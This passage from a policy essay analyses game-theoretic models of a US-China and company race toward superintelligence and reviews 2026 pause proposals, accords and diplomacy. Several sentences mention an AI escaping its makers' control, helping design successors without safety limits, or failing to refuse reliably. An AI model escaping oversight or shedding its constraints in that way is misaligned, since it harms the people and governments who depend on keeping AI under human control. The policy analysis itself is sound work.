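These thresholds produce four possible worlds, three of which can occur when two equal states compete for a winner's advantage of 1. If *C* is below 1.59, both states race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call *Preemption*. Between 1.59 and 8.86, in *Trust*, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause and race otherwise, so diplomacy can decide the outcome. Above 8.86, in *Safe Harmony*, each state pauses whatever the other does.

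*Subversion*, in which the leader pauses while the follower races, occurs only when the states are unequal. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and gains little by hurrying. The follower races because it can then raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. In the table, subversion occurs when *C* is between 0.97 and 3.66.

The results depend heavily on the uncertainty and the risk. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the threshold for equal states from 1.59 to 0.76, because a burst of speed then has less effect on who wins. Lowering the risk from 15 to 5 percent raises the threshold to 2.93.

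Even 2.93 is low if the disaster is human extinction, which most people would consider far more than three times as bad as winning a race is good. A government that keeps racing therefore probably doubts the risk is real or thinks its rival won't stop. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the international network of safety institutes that followed. But most of that government action dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

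### Would a pause reduce the lead?

In this model, the leader keeps its lead through a pause. Somebody still builds superintelligence afterwards, and a leader that had a 90 percent chance of winning before the pause still has that chance. The leader would find a pause much easier to accept than a permanent ban, which would end its chance of winning.

Suppose *C* is 2, the winner's advantage is 1, and each government values a world without superintelligence at 0.3. The first two values follow from the model, but the 0.3 is invented.

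| Outcome | Worth to the leader | Worth to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause, and one wins safely later | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| No agreement: the leader pauses and the follower races | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| A permanent ban | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Neither a pause nor a ban is acceptable to both sides. The leader prefers a pause to no agreement but would refuse a ban. The follower prefers a ban and would refuse a pause, much as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the final stage.

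A promise to share could make the pause acceptable to the follower. The follower would do better to pause if the loser could count on at least 36 percent of what the winner gets, but it would have to believe that the leader would still share after winning.

### What could a coalition change?

The model includes only two states, so it cannot show what a coalition of followers would add. Roussel and colleagues think two are enough for now because computing power and talent are so concentrated. They expect that more racers would leave less room for a pause, which counts against a coalition building its own frontier model. A coalition that doesn't race could still change some of the model's quantities.

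Reducing the winner's advantage would probably help most. Middle powers could do this by making sure the losing state kept its markets, its suppliers and some access to the winner's AI. They could also try to raise the two governments' estimates of *C* by testing models and publishing what goes wrong, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

Changing the capability gap is riskier. If *C* is 1, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would pause and only the follower would race. A chip embargo that made the two equally capable would lead both to race, because the former leader would be too likely to lose if it paused.

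The model does not include penalties, but they are easy to add. In the second table, the follower gains only 0.08 by racing instead of joining the pause, so a slightly larger penalty would deter it from racing. By imposing that penalty, the coalition would restrain the leader's rival, in practice China, and so help the leader to pause. The Dutch and Japanese export controls of 2023 gave the United States roughly this kind of help, but nobody is known to have asked for an American pause in return.

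### Why do other models disagree?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful conclusion without estimating the risk of disaster. Supporters of an American race already believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue from these beliefs that China might attack an American project before it succeeded. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could end American democracy.

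Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, like the stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. It is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if the other holds back. If they are right, a way to check compliance would be enough to stop the race.

Their argument works against people who hold those beliefs, but it depends on leaders wanting safety more than dominance. The third danger may also not deter the people who would hold the power. Katzke and Futerman expected that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but today the same companies use the same data centres for both.

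Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the disaster doesn't restrain the racers. In a simplified version of the argument, the first state to deploy superintelligence gets 1 and the other gets nothing, unless there is a disaster, which has a 15 percent chance of happening and leaves both with −*C*. A state that deploys first can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −0.15*C*. Deploying is better by 0.85 whether *C* is 2 or 2,000, because the risk of disaster is the same if the rival deploys instead.

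Tan uses the term *suicide region* for the conditions under which states deploy the technology despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse. He doubts that smaller accidents would frighten states into stopping, since the winner would still take everything.

Tan and Roussel et al. disagree because their analyses start at different moments. In Tan's, the race is already under way and each state assumes that the other is accelerating. In Roussel et al.'s model, the rival may pause too, and the danger is removed if both states pause. Tan therefore shows that it is hard to stop alone once a race has begun, but does not rule out an agreement between two governments to stop together.

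Both models support reducing what the winner gains over the loser. Tan proposes sharing the prize and finds that a large enough share for the loser eliminates the suicide region. He also proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the cost of the disaster to one player, because two players suffer it. No court could impose that liability on the United States or China, though one could impose it on a company, at least before the worst had happened.

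### Could rival companies slow down together?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the best model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time, and it may become more likely as the gap widens.

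Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single rate, the *effective hazard*. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't keep to the pace of safety research. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer stable. Between these two thresholds, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

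In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to nine-tenths of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms could then cooperate even when the danger was much smaller, because they would give up little growth by keeping to a safe pace.

Here the leader does give up its lead. When the firms hold back, the leader stops or slows down until its rival catches up, and then they advance together. It does this only if it expects the rival to slow down too once they are level. In the same example, a leader that slowed down for a rival that kept racing would earn 0.340 per unit of its current profits, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If safety research is too far behind, waiting for it costs so much that the leader races on.

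Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm that can hide its best models before releasing them can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can hold back only if the time they can hide a model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for placing outside evaluators inside companies, where they could report on models before release.

The paper suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. The comparison is loose, because the firms in its model care only about profit, while a government may fear for its survival if its rival gets ahead. Governments would also lose more than profits in a disaster, which should make them more cautious than the firms.

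### Can the leader promise not to use its advantage?

A leader that won't give up its lead could still limit how it uses that lead. Under the strategy Patell and Guest call *restraint*, the United States would try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This would serve its own interests, since a rival that believed the promise would be less likely to start a war to stop American AI. The United States did something similar at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace with the Soviet Union rather than to win a nuclear war.

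The rival cannot tell a restrained leader from an aggressive one that is pretending. The leader cannot prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the leader would lose 30 in a war, along with the 20 it hopes to gain from AI peacefully. A restrained leader would sacrifice up to 50 to prevent the war. An aggressive leader hopes to gain another 100 by dominating its rivals, so it would sacrifice up to 150. The aggressive leader would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from it.

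A signal works better if the sender loses little by keeping the promise and a lot by breaking it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost. The examples of troops and bases come from research on threats, where scholars first studied such signals.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
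| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive leader would pay it too |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets in the hands of a third party | The assets may be worth less than the gain from cheating |

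In the example, an aggressive leader would keep its promise only if it would lose more than 100 by breaking it. Patell and Guest give two reasons why the promise might still not last. The first, which they call the *power shift problem*, is that a decisive advantage could make the leader so rich and powerful that today's penalties would seem trivial. The second, the *type shift problem*, is that the leader's intentions could change, through an election or because power had changed the people who held it.

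The United States could take several steps soon. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. That law would need careful wording, because one earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI might not meet either condition. Congress could also tighten its oversight of covert action, which an administration can currently hide from most members for long periods.

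All of these constrain the leader only weakly, since a later government could reverse them. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a deposit of money, this arrangement could continue indefinitely, because the United States could keep using the chips.

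This proposal could give followers a role. A group of middle powers could host the chips, which would also give them some security against being cut off from American models. But the group would have to hold enough chips to matter, and an aggressive leader might take them back by force. Patell and Guest themselves say that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

A *foreclosure guarantee* would go further and make an attack impossible. For example, the United States could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or AI that would refuse to help subjugate another country, as in Forethought's fallback proposal, though nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. A rival would have to check the AI itself and rule out secret data centres. It would also have to be sure that the AI would not help to design a successor without the same limits, or invent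 something harmless-looking that the armed forces could turn into a weapon.

Weaker signals may still be worth sending because rivals are uncertain. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall chance of destruction is 6 percent. Signals that cut the 40 percent figure in half would lower the overall chance to 3 percent, which might be enough to prevent an attack.

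Middle powers would gain less from such a promise, because they worry more about losing access than about conquest. To address that worry, the promise would have to penalize the leader for cutting off their access.

### Did the companies or the White House accept a limit in 2026?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies already ahead.

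Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Fudenberg and Koh recommend shortening the time a company can hide its progress, and the evaluators could do that. But letting evaluators in doesn't oblige a company to slow down. If all the American companies slowed down together, Chinese developers would catch up, so the companies would probably need their government's consent.

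President Trump did not agree to a limit. He wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China, as Rendall and colleagues report. In the Roussel model's terms, he was describing a winner's advantage close to 1, which is when racing is most tempting. In November he again opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

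On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures might prevent accidents, but none of them limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it. The accord is a weak signal to other countries because a company that broke it would risk little more than its reputation. It also does not address how the United States might use AI, which a rival would want to know.

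### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments saying the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

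The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. Sharing these methods might help convince each government that the other takes the danger seriously, which matters a great deal in the world of Trust. An incident channel might also stop one side from mistaking an accident for sabotage.

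Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

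The two governments are not known to have agreed by then to anything that would reduce the American lead, and Washington was trying to preserve it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its November chip rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump also said the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Under that policy China would get better chips over time but would stay about as far behind. The naval treaty of 1922, by contrast, set numerical limits on every signatory's fleet, including the American one.

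Other countries took no part in the dialogue, and only Americans signed the accord. The chip rule's licence requirement covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, while Asia-Pacific leaders were gathering in the same city for their annual summit.

A real agreement between the two powers might not help the followers either. If Washington and Beijing both paused, everyone would be safer for a while. But they could also agree to keep the technology to themselves, and the five governments in the example would then face two suppliers with less reason to compete for their business.
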